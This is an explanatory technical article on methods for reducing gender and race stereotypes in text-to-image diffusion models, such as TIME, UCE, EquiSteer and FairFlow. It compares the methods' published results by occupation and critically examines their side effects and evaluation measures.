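Developers can weaken a link such as the one between nurses and women without retraining the whole generator. A single-concept edit targets one concept or attribute by changing the model's weights, the prompt's vectors or the denoiser's activations. Most published tests cover gender by occupation. The best weight edit of 2023 left occupations an average of about 11 percentage points from an even gender split. A 2026 method came within 5 points, in a different test with eight occupations.

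### Where the link between "nurse" and "female" sits

Researchers have found gender information in the text encoder, in the cross-attention layers and in the rest of the denoiser.

The study of LAION-400M showed that CLIP places words closer to pictures of the gender they appear with in captions. Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, tested whether a denoiser responds to gender in CLIP's vectors. They changed only the single CLIP vector that summarises the prompt in FLUX.1-dev. Adding a "female" direction at a strength of about 0.75 turned generated carpenters into women, while turning nurses into men took a strength of about 1.5.

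*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) edits the cross-attention layers instead. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 of them, each with a key matrix and a value matrix that convert word vectors into the keys and values described earlier. These matrices take only text as input, so a change to them affects a word in the same way at every step and for every image. They make up 2.2% of the denoiser's parameters, yet changing them alone can alter which gender the model usually shows for a profession.

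The outputs of these cross-attention layers carry information about gender from the first denoising step. *EquiSteer* takes the dot product of these outputs with a "male" direction, and a larger value means the output points more strongly in that direction. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the values were clearly higher for prompts like "a photo of a male doctor" than for "a photo of a doctor". This shows that a gender stated in the prompt passes through cross-attention, but it is weaker evidence of where the default gender comes from when the prompt states none.

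Evidence suggests that the default arises in the rest of the denoiser. Zaleska and colleagues could predict unstated attributes better from self-attention than from cross-attention. In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the text vectors inside Stable Diffusion 3, which updates them during generation. When the prompt named only an occupation, its vectors soon moved toward those of a prompt that also named the stereotyped attribute. Chen and colleagues attribute this to feedback from the half-formed image. The network's weights could also cause some of the drift, since they transform the text vectors at every layer.

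The experiments show that developers can intervene in several places, but an edit that works in one place does not prove that the association is stored there. Adding "female" to a prompt for a doctor also produces female doctors, even though the stereotype was not in the prompt.

### Rewriting the cross-attention weights

Orgad and colleagues' method, TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing), takes a source prompt, such as "a CEO", and a destination prompt, such as "a female CEO". The text encoder converts both into vectors, and TIME matches each source word's vector c_i with the vector c_i* of the same word in the destination. It discards the vector for "female", but the encoder processes words in context, so "CEO" has a different vector in the second prompt.

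The old matrix W would map the destination vector to v_i* = Wc_i*. TIME looks for a new matrix W′ that maps the source vector to nearly the same place while staying close to W. It minimises

Σ_i ‖W′c_i − v_i*‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution directly, with no training:

W′ = (λW + Σ_i v_i*c_iᵀ)(λI + Σ_i c_ic_iᵀ)⁻¹

TIME applies the same formula to every key and value matrix, which takes about 0.4 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

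The effect is easiest to see with a single word whose vector c has length 1. The solution then simplifies to

W′c = (λWc + v*) / (λ + 1)

This is a weighted average of the old output and the target. At λ = 1 the output for "CEO" moves halfway to that for "female CEO", and a smaller λ moves it further. For any other word d, the formula gives

W′d = Wd + (c·d)(v* − Wc) / (λ + 1)

The output for "manager" therefore also shifts if its vector overlaps with that of "CEO", which is one source of spillover.

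The edit moves "CEO" partway toward "female CEO", and the starting noise then determines the gender shown in each picture. At the right λ, about half of the noise draws produce a woman. Orgad and colleagues searched for this λ separately for each of 35 professions, using prompts of the form "A photo of a CEO".

They then tested other prompts, such as "A CEO laughing", generating 24 images for each of five prompts per profession. Their score is equivalent to the deviation ratio for gender, where 0 means an even split and 1 means only one gender. Editing lowered the average score from 0.57 to 0.28. The share of women rose from 2% to 50% among farmers and from 4% to 35% among CEOs, and fell from 99% to 56% among housekeepers. Some edits overshot, moving teachers from 85% women to 35% and lawyers from 29% to 62%. Prompts that stated a gender mostly still worked. After edits toward women, for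 instance, prompts for male professionals produced men 88.4% of the time, down from 94%.

When Orgad and colleagues edited all the professions together with one shared λ, the average fell only to 0.48. The term λ‖W′ − W‖² discourages change in every direction equally, so it cannot protect particular words. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced it with a list of concepts to preserve. Their method, UCE, minimises

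Σ_{c∈E} ‖W′c − v*‖² + Σ_{c∈P} ‖W′c − Wc‖²

where E contains the concepts to edit and P those to leave unchanged. The solution has the same form as before:

W′ = (Σ_E v*cᵀ + Σ_P Wccᵀ)(Σ_E ccᵀ + Σ_P ccᵀ)⁻¹

If P contained one equally weighted vector along each axis instead of real concepts, this would reduce to TIME.

UCE also defines its targets differently. It adds attribute vectors a₁, a₂ and so on, such as those for "male" and "female", to the occupation's vector:

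v* = W(c + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …)

The weights α determine the mix, and UCE finds them by trial and error:

1. Generate images for each occupation on the edit list and have CLIP label the gender.
2. If every group's share is within 5 percentage points of its target, move the occupation to the preserve list.
3. Otherwise, adjust its α values in proportion to the remaining gap.
4. Solve for the new matrices and start again, until the edit list is empty.

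On Stable Diffusion, with 250 images per profession, this reduced the average deviation from 0.67 to 0.22. In the same test, TIME reached 0.44, or 0.31 with a preserve list. Both the list and the new way of setting targets seem to help.

The stopping rule allows a deviation of at most 0.10 on this scale, but the final average was more than twice that. One likely reason is that the loop stops at the first favourable measurement, which may be favourable partly by chance. Later edits may also shift occupations that are already on the preserve list.

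For race, Gandikota and colleagues showed example images but no counts, because they considered automatic race labels too error-prone.

### The results by occupation

The supplement to *MIST*, a paper on editing combinations of attributes, has the fullest comparison of these early methods. It covers 36 occupations and includes two more methods from 2023. Debias-VL changes the prompt's embedding, and Concept Algebra changes the denoiser's noise predictions. The scores below are deviation ratios again, so 0.20 means a 60/40 split.

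| Occupation | Original | TIME | UCE | Debias-VL | Concept Algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Nurse | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Labourer | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Developer | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| CEO | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Doctor | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Lawyer | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
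| Teacher | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Clerk | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Counselor | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Average of all 36 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

The reported averages are accurate to within about 0.01. The 36 rows average 0.67 for the original model, 0.45 for TIME and 0.23 for UCE. MIST's own method averages 0.13.

TIME has a serious problem that these averages do not show. It increased the skew in all eight occupations that started with a deviation below 0.40, raising their average deviation from 0.19 to 0.53. The split for counselors went from about 53/47 to 87/13. UCE made only three of the 36 occupations worse, including counselors. A developer who used either method on every occupation would increase the skew in some that needed no correction.

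The table is not an independent test of UCE, since its scores for existing methods match those of Gandikota and colleagues to the last digit for all five occupations listed in their paper. The table also puts TIME at a disadvantage. TIME's score of 0.44 is close to what Orgad and colleagues got by editing all professions together, and they did much better editing one profession at a time. Editing one at a time is enough for a developer who only wants to correct "CEO", but not for a general-purpose generator.

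### Changing the prompt's embedding

Debias-VL uses an idea from research on language. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues represented gender in word vectors by a direction, roughly the difference between "he" and "she", and removed it by projection. For an embedding e and a direction u of length 1, the projected embedding is

e′ = e − (e·u)u

The result has no component along u. Debias-VL learns a projection that brings pairs such as "male doctor" and "female doctor" close together. FairImagen (2025) projects the prompt's CLIP embedding into a space chosen to contain little demographic information, and can add random noise.

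Projection is weak against strong stereotypes because an embedding with gender removed still encodes "nurse", and the denoiser can fill in the missing gender as it would for any prompt that doesn't specify one. The table is consistent with this explanation, as Debias-VL left construction workers at 1.00 and nurses at 0.87.

Sambandham and Schön add a direction instead of removing one. For an attribute A, they average the difference that the attribute makes to the embeddings of K = 10 professions:

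v_A = (1/K) Σ_k [E(prompt_k with A) − E(prompt_k)]

The method rescales the attribute vector v_A to length 1 and stores it. For each new image, it randomly picks an attribute from the target distribution, multiplies that attribute's vector by a strength α, and adds the result to the prompt's embedding. With equal odds for "male" and "female", about half of the images should show women, regardless of which gender the generator shows by default for the occupation.

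The test covered four professions that were not used to compute the vectors, with α = 1.25 and 100 images per profession. The scores below are gender entropies, where 1 means an even split and 0 means only one gender.

| Profession | FLUX.1-dev, original | Debias-VL | Embedding arithmetic | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, original | Debias-VL | Embedding arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire fighter | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
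| Mechanic | 0.08 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| Flight attendant | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Nurse | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.81 |

The method worked very well for the two mostly male jobs. It was less reliable for flight attendants on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, where an entropy of 0.39 means about 8 of the 100 images showed the rarer gender. A fixed strength seems too weak for some stereotypes.

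To check whether a nurse still looked like a nurse after editing, Sambandham and Schön asked three vision-language models and averaged the probability they gave to "yes". On FLUX.1-dev, the average stayed at 0.57 for nurses and fell from 0.64 to 0.61 for mechanics. At strengths above 3, the profession became much harder to recognise.

The vectors for "male" and "female" correlate positively rather than pointing in opposite directions, perhaps because both words make the prompt more clearly about a person. A single "he minus she" axis therefore leaves out part of what naming a gender does to an embedding. The race vectors also overlap.

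The method also applies one vector to the whole picture, so for "a team of doctors" it could produce all-male and all-female teams in equal numbers. An audit that counted people across all the images would find a perfect gender balance even though no team was mixed.

A newer method, described in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026), adjusts the embedding while the picture forms. At intermediate steps, it estimates the finished picture, scores the estimate with CLIP, and changes the embedding so that the next estimate looks more like the target gender. Penalties keep the embedding close to the profession and to the original embedding. Timing matters because the estimated picture is too noisy for CLIP to judge at the very start, and late changes affect only details. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, with six professions, the discrepancy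 for gender fell from 0.54 to 0.13. A different classifier, FairFace, did the final labelling, so the improvement is less likely to be just an artefact of tuning to CLIP's scores.

### Directions and features inside the denoiser

Stable Diffusion versions up to XL denoise with a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to a small grid and then expands it again. Kwon and colleagues found in 2023 that activations at the narrowest point, often called h-space, vary in meaningful ways. Adding a suitable vector there can change a face's gender or age. Later methods differ mainly in how they find the vector and decide when to use it.

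*FairGen* learns its directions without labelled images and places them in the cross-attention layers. For each attribute value, it attaches a small adapter to every such layer, which changes the output from Wx to

Wx + (qᵀx)p

Only the vectors p and q are new. To train the "female" adapter, FairGen takes the frozen model's noise predictions for "CEO" and for "female", and sets the target

ε(CEO) + η[ε(female) − ε(CEO)]

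The adapter learns to produce this mixture when the prompt contains only "CEO". At generation time, the system picks one adapter at random according to the target distribution. In the paper's example for "a photo of a worker", the ratio of men to women changed from 13:2 to 8:7. This illustrates the method, but 15 images are too few to measure how well it works.

DiffLens (Shi et al., 2025) edits individual features rather than a whole direction. It trains a sparse autoencoder on h-space to represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. It then uses labelled images to find which features carry the attribute, and edits those directly. In principle, this has fewer side effects than adding one vector that may mix gender with hair, clothing or lighting.

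D'Audiffret and colleagues compare published results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on occupation prompts. The first three columns of numbers give the fairness discrepancy from equal shares. For gender, 0.564 corresponds to a split of about 90/10 and 0.046 to about 53/47. The last column gives FID after the gender correction, where lower is better.

| Method | Gender | Age | Race | FID (gender) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
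| Original model | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 | 120.1 |
| Latent editing (Kwon and colleagues) | 0.408 | 0.682 | 0.524 | 166.1 |
| Guidance from *Balancing Act* | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 | 151.7 |
| Latent direction (2024) | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 | 129.4 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 | 112.8 |
| Self-attention method (Zaleska and colleagues) | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.266 | 122.1 |
| Debias Anything | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.195 | 113.8 |

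DiffLens nearly eliminated the gender and age skews and improved FID, but it corrected less than a third of the discrepancy for race, so a developer can't assume it will work as well for every attribute. Most of these figures come from the DiffLens paper itself. D'Audiffret and colleagues reran only the original model, and their results agreed with the paper's.

Debias Anything needs no labelled images. It trains a small network, once per generator, to predict from the denoiser's activations how an image-text model would represent the finished picture. The user describes the attribute values in sentences such as "a photo of a young person", and the differences between the sentences' embeddings give the directions in which to push the images. At each denoising step, the method divides a batch of images among the values according to the target shares. It assigns images to values they already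 resemble as far as the quotas allow, then pushes them towards those values. The method gave similar results for all three attributes, though male nurses remained hard to produce. The quotas apply to a batch, so someone who requests one picture at a time gets no guarantee of balance.

### Steering attention while the picture forms

EquiSteer changes the cross-attention outputs during generation, without altering the weights or the prompt. Much like embedding arithmetic, it starts from pairs of prompts with and without an attribute, which it uses to compute a steering vector for every cross-attention layer and every step. Simply adding these vectors causes two problems. A vector strong enough to overcome a stereotype may also override a user's request for "a male nurse", and adding "male" to an image that is already becoming female can produce an ambiguous face.

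To respect explicit requests, EquiSteer first checks whether the prompt states an attribute. At the first step, it takes the dot product between the steering vector s and the cross-attention output at every position in the image, and keeps the largest value. If that value is above a threshold, the generator runs unchanged. The threshold is halfway between the average value for prompts that name the attribute and the average for those that don't.

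Below the threshold, the method picks a gender at random and edits the output at each layer in two steps. It first removes the parts that lie along any of the gender directions:

h_clean = (I − UUᵀ)h

where h is the cross-attention output and the columns of U span those directions. It then adds the chosen gender's vector:

h_new = h_clean + αs

The strength α is the average dot product for prompts that state this gender, so the edit imitates the signal of an explicit request.

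The random choice sets only gender, so the added women's skin colour, age and clothes still come from the generator's own associations.

These are the rarer gender's shares of the 1,000 images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated for each profession. TEI is a 2025 method that changes the prompt's embedding.

| Profession (rarer gender) | Original | UCE | TEI | EquiSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO (women) | 3.0% | 2.7% | 38.9% | 48.3% |
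| Doctor (women) | 8.1% | 4.9% | 33.4% | 50.0% |
| Pilot (women) | 15.0% | 24.4% | 40.8% | 41.6% |
| Technician (women) | 0.7% | 0.5% | 16.4% | 37.5% |
| Fashion designer (men) | 7.8% | 1.8% | 45.1% | 50.4% |
| Librarian (men) | 19.4% | 29.7% | 42.1% | 47.3% |
| Teacher (men) | 22.2% | 15.5% | 49.2% | 42.1% |
| Nurse (men) | 0.7% | 0.3% | 3.9% | 43.2% |

EquiSteer's average distance from an even split was 5 points, compared with 40 for the original model. The difference from TEI is clearest for nurses. On Stable Diffusion XL, the distance fell from 38 to 7.5 points, and on SANA, a newer generator, it fell from 47 to 10.

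The results for UCE contradict those of Gandikota and colleagues. They reported a deviation of 0.20 for doctors, which means 40% or 60% women, whereas here UCE produced only 4.9% women. The UCE model's images also matched their prompts much less closely, with a CLIP score of 18.1 compared with 26.4 for the original model. Gandikota and colleagues saw the score drop that sharply only after removing 500 or more artists' styles, so the edit tested here may have damaged the generator as a whole. How well UCE works will remain unclear until someone repeats the comparison.

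An ablation test in *EquiSteer* shows why the method needs all its parts. Adding vectors alone left an average distance of 16.5 points, and removing the old gender signal first reduced this to 9.5, but that combination often failed to follow prompts that specified a man. Adding a check for explicit requests almost eliminated these failures and reduced the distance to 5.1 points.

The check applies to the whole image, so the method works less well when several people appear. For prompts with more than one subject, the distance on SANA fell only from 29.5 to 15.5 points.

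### Generators without separate cross-attention

SANA is a transformer, so it is built from attention layers and lacks the U-Net's narrow middle, but it still has separate cross-attention layers. FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 instead use joint attention, which puts words and image regions into one sequence and lets each influence the other. They therefore lack the separate cross-attention layers that several of the edits above depend on.

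In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same vector for "nurse" enters every cross-attention layer at every step, so TIME and UCE can treat it as a fixed input c and solve for a matrix that maps it to the target. With joint attention, the network updates the word vectors at every layer. After the first layer, the vector for "nurse" depends on the starting noise, the step and the partly formed image, so there is no single c to put into the equations. In FLUX.1-dev's later layers, the same matrices process both words and image regions, so changing them for a word would also alter the image features. EquiSteer has no separate cross-attention output to steer, and h-space methods have no bottleneck to edit. Edits to the prompt's embedding still work because they take effect before the denoiser starts.

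Chen and colleagues therefore searched for new places to intervene. They generated pairs of images from the same noise, with prompts that named the same occupation but different genders or races. They then reran the first prompt and replaced the output of one layer with the corresponding output from the second run, only for the image regions and only early in generation. If the result was closer to the second image, they inferred that the layer carried information about the attribute.

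Layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 stood out in FLUX.1-dev, as did layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22 in Stable Diffusion 3. Chen and colleagues concluded from the attention patterns that the earliest of these layers set the layout, the middle ones bring in the attribute from the text, and the late ones spread it across the image. However, the test measures overall visual similarity rather than gender, so a layer that only copies the second picture's composition would also score well. This may explain why the earliest layers rank so high.

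Their method, FairFlow, learns one steering vector per attribute value for each of these layers. Training minimises

L = L_hub + 0.2 L_out + 0.01 L_size

L_hub is the distance between the steered activations and those for the prompt that names the target attribute. L_out is the same distance measured on the denoiser's output, and L_size penalises long vectors. FairFlow adds the vectors to the image regions early in generation, then rescales the activations to their original length. This added 0.056 seconds per image on Stable Diffusion 3.

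The researchers tested 100 occupations, with six images per prompt. Their fairness score runs from 0 (only one group) to 1 (equal shares). The comparison includes Fair Diffusion, which they implemented by adding instructions to the prompt, and Weak Guidance, which adds an attribute's embedding to the prompt's. BiasNeuron retrains selected neurons.

| Method | FLUX.1-dev, gender | FLUX.1-dev, race | Stable Diffusion 3, gender | Stable Diffusion 3, race |
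|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.084 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.176 |
| FairImagen | 0.236 | 0.224 | 0.173 | 0.218 |
| BiasNeuron | 0.276 | 0.245 | 0.128 | 0.160 |
| Weak Guidance | 0.486 | 0.254 | 0.300 | 0.174 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.244 | 0.464 | 0.648 | 0.468 |
| FairFlow | 0.600 | 0.489 | 0.597 | 0.656 |

Fair Diffusion did slightly better on gender in Stable Diffusion 3, but its image-quality score fell from 0.749 to 0.484. FairFlow's fell only to 0.739. FairImagen, which relies on projection, again achieved little.

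FairFlow's gender scores may be better than they look because the samples are small. If the researchers calculated a separate score for each occupation from its six images, a generator that chose every person's gender by coin flip would average only about 0.69.

The results only partly support the idea that a few special layers control the attribute. On Stable Diffusion 3, steering at randomly chosen layers raised the gender score from 0.113 to 0.430, about two thirds of the gain from steering at the selected layers. The way FairFlow computes its vectors mattered more. When the researchers skipped training and used the raw difference between the two runs' activations, the score was 0.090, no better than with no edit. They suggest that raw differences also pick up changes in background and lighting.

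## What single-concept edits leave behind or shift

Most tests of single-concept edits measure how close the generator comes to an even gender split. The invented table of 100 doctors shows how such an edit can also affect skin colour.

### Reweighting the hundred doctors

Suppose a gender edit works by pure reweighting, so the generator still draws the same kinds of men and women and only their proportions change. The invented generator produces 80 men and 20 women per 100 images, so an even split means multiplying the counts for both groups of men by 50/80 and for both groups of women by 50/20.

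| | Lighter-skinned men | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned women | Women | Lighter-skinned | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42 | 38 | 18 | 2 | 20% | 60% | 8.1 |
| Gender reweighted | 26.25 | 23.75 | 45 | 5 | 50% | 71% | 8.1 |
| Then skin colour reweighted | 18.4 | 41.3 | 31.6 | 8.7 | 40% | 50% | 8.1 |
| Both in turn, until nothing changes | 13 | 37 | 37 | 13 | 50% | 50% | 8.1 |

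Reweighting gender raises the number of darker-skinned women from 2 to 5, but it also makes the doctors lighter-skinned overall, because nine in ten of the added women are lighter-skinned. If the developer then evens out skin colour, women fall back to 40%. Repeating the two corrections in turn, which statisticians call iterative proportional fitting, eventually brings both attributes to 50/50. Separate audits of gender and skin colour would then show no imbalance, but the generator would still produce almost three lighter-skinned women for every darker-skinned one, and the reverse among men.

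The odds ratio never moves, and a short proof shows why. Call the four cells a, b, c and d, in the order of the table. The odds ratio is

(c/d) / (a/b) = bc / ad

Reweighting gender multiplies a and b by some factor m, and c and d by some factor w. The new ratio is

(mb × wc) / (ma × wd) = bc / ad

because m and w cancel. Reweighting skin colour multiplies a and c by one factor and b and d by another, and these cancel in the same way. No sequence of such corrections can change the odds ratio, however long it is. An empty cell also stays empty, so a generator that never produces darker-skinned women would still produce none.

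This result determines the final cells. When both shares are 50/50, the two larger cells each equal x and the two smaller ones each equal 50 − x. Then (x/(50 − x))² = 8.14, so x is about 37.

In one respect, the correction strengthens the link between gender and skin colour. In the original images, the best guess for a doctor's skin colour is "lighter" regardless of gender, and it is right 60% of the time. In the fully corrected images, knowing the gender raises the accuracy of the best guess from 50% to 74%. Mutual information rises from 0.08 to 0.17 bits.

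Real edits may not behave like pure reweighting. Suppose an edit decides the gender in each picture by a coin flip and leaves the skin colour alone. The 60 lighter-skinned doctors become 30 men and 30 women, the 40 darker-skinned ones become 20 and 20, and the odds ratio is 1. This edit and reweighting both get a perfect score for gender, but the share of lighter-skinned doctors is 60% after this edit and 71% after reweighting. Reweighting is therefore a benchmark for real edits, which can be tested against it just by counting skin colours before and after a gender edit. An edit that steers "doctor" toward "female doctor" could produce a share between these two or outside that range, since the women a generator draws on request may differ from those it draws unprompted.

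### Estimating spillover before making an edit

Shukla and colleagues estimate such side effects with BiasConnect, a tool that changes only the prompts. For each attribute, it uses counterfactual prompts that name the possible values, such as "A photo of a male musician" and "A photo of a female musician". The generator makes 48 images for the original prompt and 48 for each counterfactual. A vision-language model then labels each image for gender, age, ethnicity, body type, disability, clothing, emotion and setting.

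Pooling equal numbers of male and female musicians simulates a generator with a corrected gender split, and the tool checks what this does to age or clothing. Let w_y be the distance of attribute y from its target, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The Intersectional Sensitivity of y to a correction of x is

IS_xy = w_y(original prompt) − w_y(balanced on x)

The value is positive when correcting x also brings y closer to its target, and negative when it pushes y further away.

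For the reweighted doctors, correcting gender raises the distance for skin colour from 0.20 to 0.425, a sensitivity of −0.225. Correcting skin colour raises the distance for gender from 0.60 to 0.65, a sensitivity of only −0.05. The same correlation can therefore cause a large side effect when one attribute is corrected and a small one when the other is.

In real generators, diversifying one attribute can make another less or more diverse. Diversifying the ethnicity of athletes made their gender split less even (−0.40), because the South Asian athletes were mostly men. Diversifying the clothing of librarians in Stable Diffusion 3.5 also diversified their emotions (+0.31).

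Two attributes can be dependent even when the sensitivity is zero. The invented generator with even shares and a strong correlation (10, 40, 40 and 10) scores zero in both directions, because balancing an attribute that is already balanced changes nothing, yet its odds ratio is 16. *Bias Connect* (Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, came closer to testing dependence. It used a chi-square test for whether the distribution of y differed between the counterfactual prompts, and kept only pairs of attributes with a p-value below 0.0001. That test would flag this generator, but the later version's method omits the test.

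### How good the estimates are

The work started from the pilot in which Shukla and colleagues corrected eight attributes one at a time with ITI-GEN, which learns additions to the prompt from reference images. Correcting one attribute worsened others in 29.4% of cases. This percentage alone is weak evidence of spillover because it counts a worsening of any size, and sets of 48 images vary by chance. Even if the corrections had no effect on other attributes, those attributes' scores would get worse about as often as they got better.

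Comparing the estimates with the results of a real correction is more informative. BiasConnect's sensitivities had an average correlation of 0.65 with those measured after correction with ITI-GEN, and the correlation for musicians was 0.91. But both sets of scores subtract a new distance from the same starting distance, so they would be correlated even if the estimates predicted nothing. If the three distances varied independently and by equal amounts, the correlation would be 0.5. Correcting through the prompt instead gave a correlation of 0.95, which the researchers call unsurprising because BiasConnect uses similar prompts.

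Labelling errors and the number of images also affect the scores. Randomly changing 5% of the vision-language model's answers changed the scores by 10%, and changing 10% changed them by 17.3%. The model had an 18% error rate in earlier work, although Shukla and colleagues expect it to do better with multiple-choice questions. Cutting the number of images from 48 to 40 changed the scores by 10.5%, and cutting it to 16 changed them by 31.3%.

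The choice of target can reverse the sign of the score. When the target was equal shares of formal and informal clothes, a mix of the two among computer programmers improved the clothing score of Kandinsky 2.2, an open image generator, by 0.88. The same mix scored −0.79 when the researchers used a real-world target of 48 pictures from Google Images, in which most programmers dressed informally.

### Letting one correction do the work of two

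InterMit, an algorithm from the same paper, uses the sensitivities to decide which attribute to correct. The user picks attributes, gives each a weight and sets the targets. InterMit then computes the weighted average of the distances. If the average exceeds 0.35, InterMit corrects the attribute whose correction should lower it most, generates new images and repeats.

Each correction splits the prompt into more specific ones. Correcting the setting and then the clothing of "a nurse" produces four prompts, one for each combination of indoors or outdoors with formal or informal clothes, and each gets the same number of images.

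On Stable Diffusion 1.4, with two to five attributes per occupation, InterMit reached an average distance of 0.33, compared with 0.52 for ITI-GEN. It corrected 2.38 attributes on average, while ITI-GEN corrected all 3.15. InterMit also had a higher automatic quality score, at 0.82 against 0.73. However, the comparison doesn't show how much the choice of attributes contributed, because the methods also edit differently: InterMit rewrites prompts, while ITI-GEN learns additions to them. The researchers also overrode ITI-GEN's three-attribute limit to run the test.

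One attribute can remain heavily skewed even when the average distance is much lower. For lawyers, the task was to correct gender and emotion with equal weight, but InterMit corrected only emotion and stopped at an average distance of 0.33. That average could come from a distance of 0 for emotion and 0.66 for gender, which would be an 83/17 gender split. For chefs, where the attributes were disability and emotion, the distance was still 0.69 after InterMit corrected both.

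InterMit saves steps by exploiting correlations between attributes, which is a drawback if the aim is to remove those correlations. Shukla and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew informally dressed librarians as happy and formally dressed ones as serious, so mixing the clothes also mixed the emotions without a separate correction. Both attributes then score well, but a happy librarian in formal clothes is still rare. In another example, correcting ethnicity alone also evened out age, probably because the generator draws some ethnic groups older than others, a link the correction leaves in place.

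### Attention maps as evidence of hidden bias

An edit might even out the pictures while the network goes on linking the occupation to a gender internally. Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues (2025), in *BIASMAP*, looked for such links in the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. For a picture of an architect, they computed one map of the regions most associated with the word "architect" and another for "gender", a word that the original prompt doesn't contain. They kept the top 30% of each map, called these regions A and B, and measured how far they coincide:

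IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This ratio, intersection over union, is 1 if the regions are identical. Two unrelated regions of this size would score about 0.18 by chance.

The table gives the results for gender, averaged over 20 occupations with 100 images each. The gender gap is the difference between the shares of men and women, so 0.59 means roughly an 80/20 split.

| Method | Gender gap | Overlap |
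|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.59 | 0.363 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.14 | 0.393 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.17 | 0.358 |
| UCE | 0.25 | 0.352 |
| H-space editing | 0.09 | 0.312 |
| BiasMap | 0.48 | 0.215 |
| Fair Diffusion with BiasMap | 0.16 | 0.189 |

BiasMap reduces the overlap during generation. At every step, it computes a smooth version of the ratio, E, and adjusts the guided noise prediction to lower it:

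ε̂ = ε_guided + λ√(1 − ᾱ_t) ∇E

Here λ sets the strength, ᾱ_t depends on the noise level, and ∇E is the direction in which E increases fastest. A larger λ lowers the overlap further, but FID more than doubled at four times the standard strength.

Fair Diffusion removed most of the gender gap, yet the overlap rose slightly. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that balanced outputs can hide entangled concepts.

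This conclusion holds only if overlap is a sign of bias, which is doubtful. The prompts asked for "a photo of the face of" an architect or a nurse. The face is part of the architect and also shows the architect's gender, so the two maps should overlap even in a generator that draws women and men equally often. The word "gender" also covers both women and men, so its map cannot show which the generator draws more often.

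The paper's figures for individual occupations suggest that overlap does not indicate bias. If it did, occupations with more overlap should have more skewed pictures, but across the 20 occupations in the original model, the correlation between overlap and skew is about −0.3 for gender and 0.03 for race. Drivers, for example, had one of the lowest overlaps (0.214) and an 84/16 gender split, while journalists had twice as much overlap (0.434) and a 51/49 split.

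Chakraborty and colleagues tested the measure by comparing the map for "race" with the maps for eight other words. Overlap was highest for "ethnicity" (0.40), compared with 0.25 for "language". This shows that words with related meanings have similar maps, but not that the generator prefers one race for a given job.

Reducing the overlap directly gave mixed results. Cutting it by 41% narrowed the gender gap only from 0.59 to 0.48, but when BiasMap targeted race, the race gap fell from 0.82 to 0.38. The race result suggests some connection between the overlap and the gap, though separating the two regions may also disturb the generator's usual faces for other reasons. The size of the reduction is also uncertain, because the summary gives an average gender overlap of 0.189 for Fair Diffusion with BiasMap, while the paper's values for the 20 occupations average 0.30.

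Edited models may well retain hidden links between attributes, but overlapping attention maps are poor evidence for them. A more direct test is to change the prompt and see whether the bias comes back.

### Adding a pink hat

In *How Bias Binds*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) added clothes and objects to occupation prompts, as in "an assistant wearing a pink hat". In unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5, these additions alone changed the gender split. Their skew score is 0 for an even split and close to 1 when almost everyone has the same gender. Adding a scarf raised the score for assistants from below 0.6 to over 0.9, while adding a briefcase made the split for secretaries more even. Blue hats increased the skew for physicians, perhaps because of surgical caps, and green hats increased it for assistants but had less effect on farmers and guards.

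Reweighting explains why a correction for "assistant" might not carry over to more detailed prompts. Suppose adding a pink hat to the prompt multiplies the odds of generating a woman by five. A generator reweighted to produce women and men equally often for "an assistant" would produce women 83% of the time for "an assistant wearing a pink hat". The correction changes the overall odds but not the correlation between hats and gender.

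The researchers compared several debiasing methods with and without such additions. SelfDisc adds learned directions in h-space, FairQueue changes the prompt's embedding partway through generation, and CBC is the researchers' own method. A higher match score means the images fit the prompt better.

| Method | Skew, plain prompts | Match, plain prompts | Skew, with additions | Match, with additions |
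|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| SelfDisc | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| FairQueue | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| CBC | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.62 |

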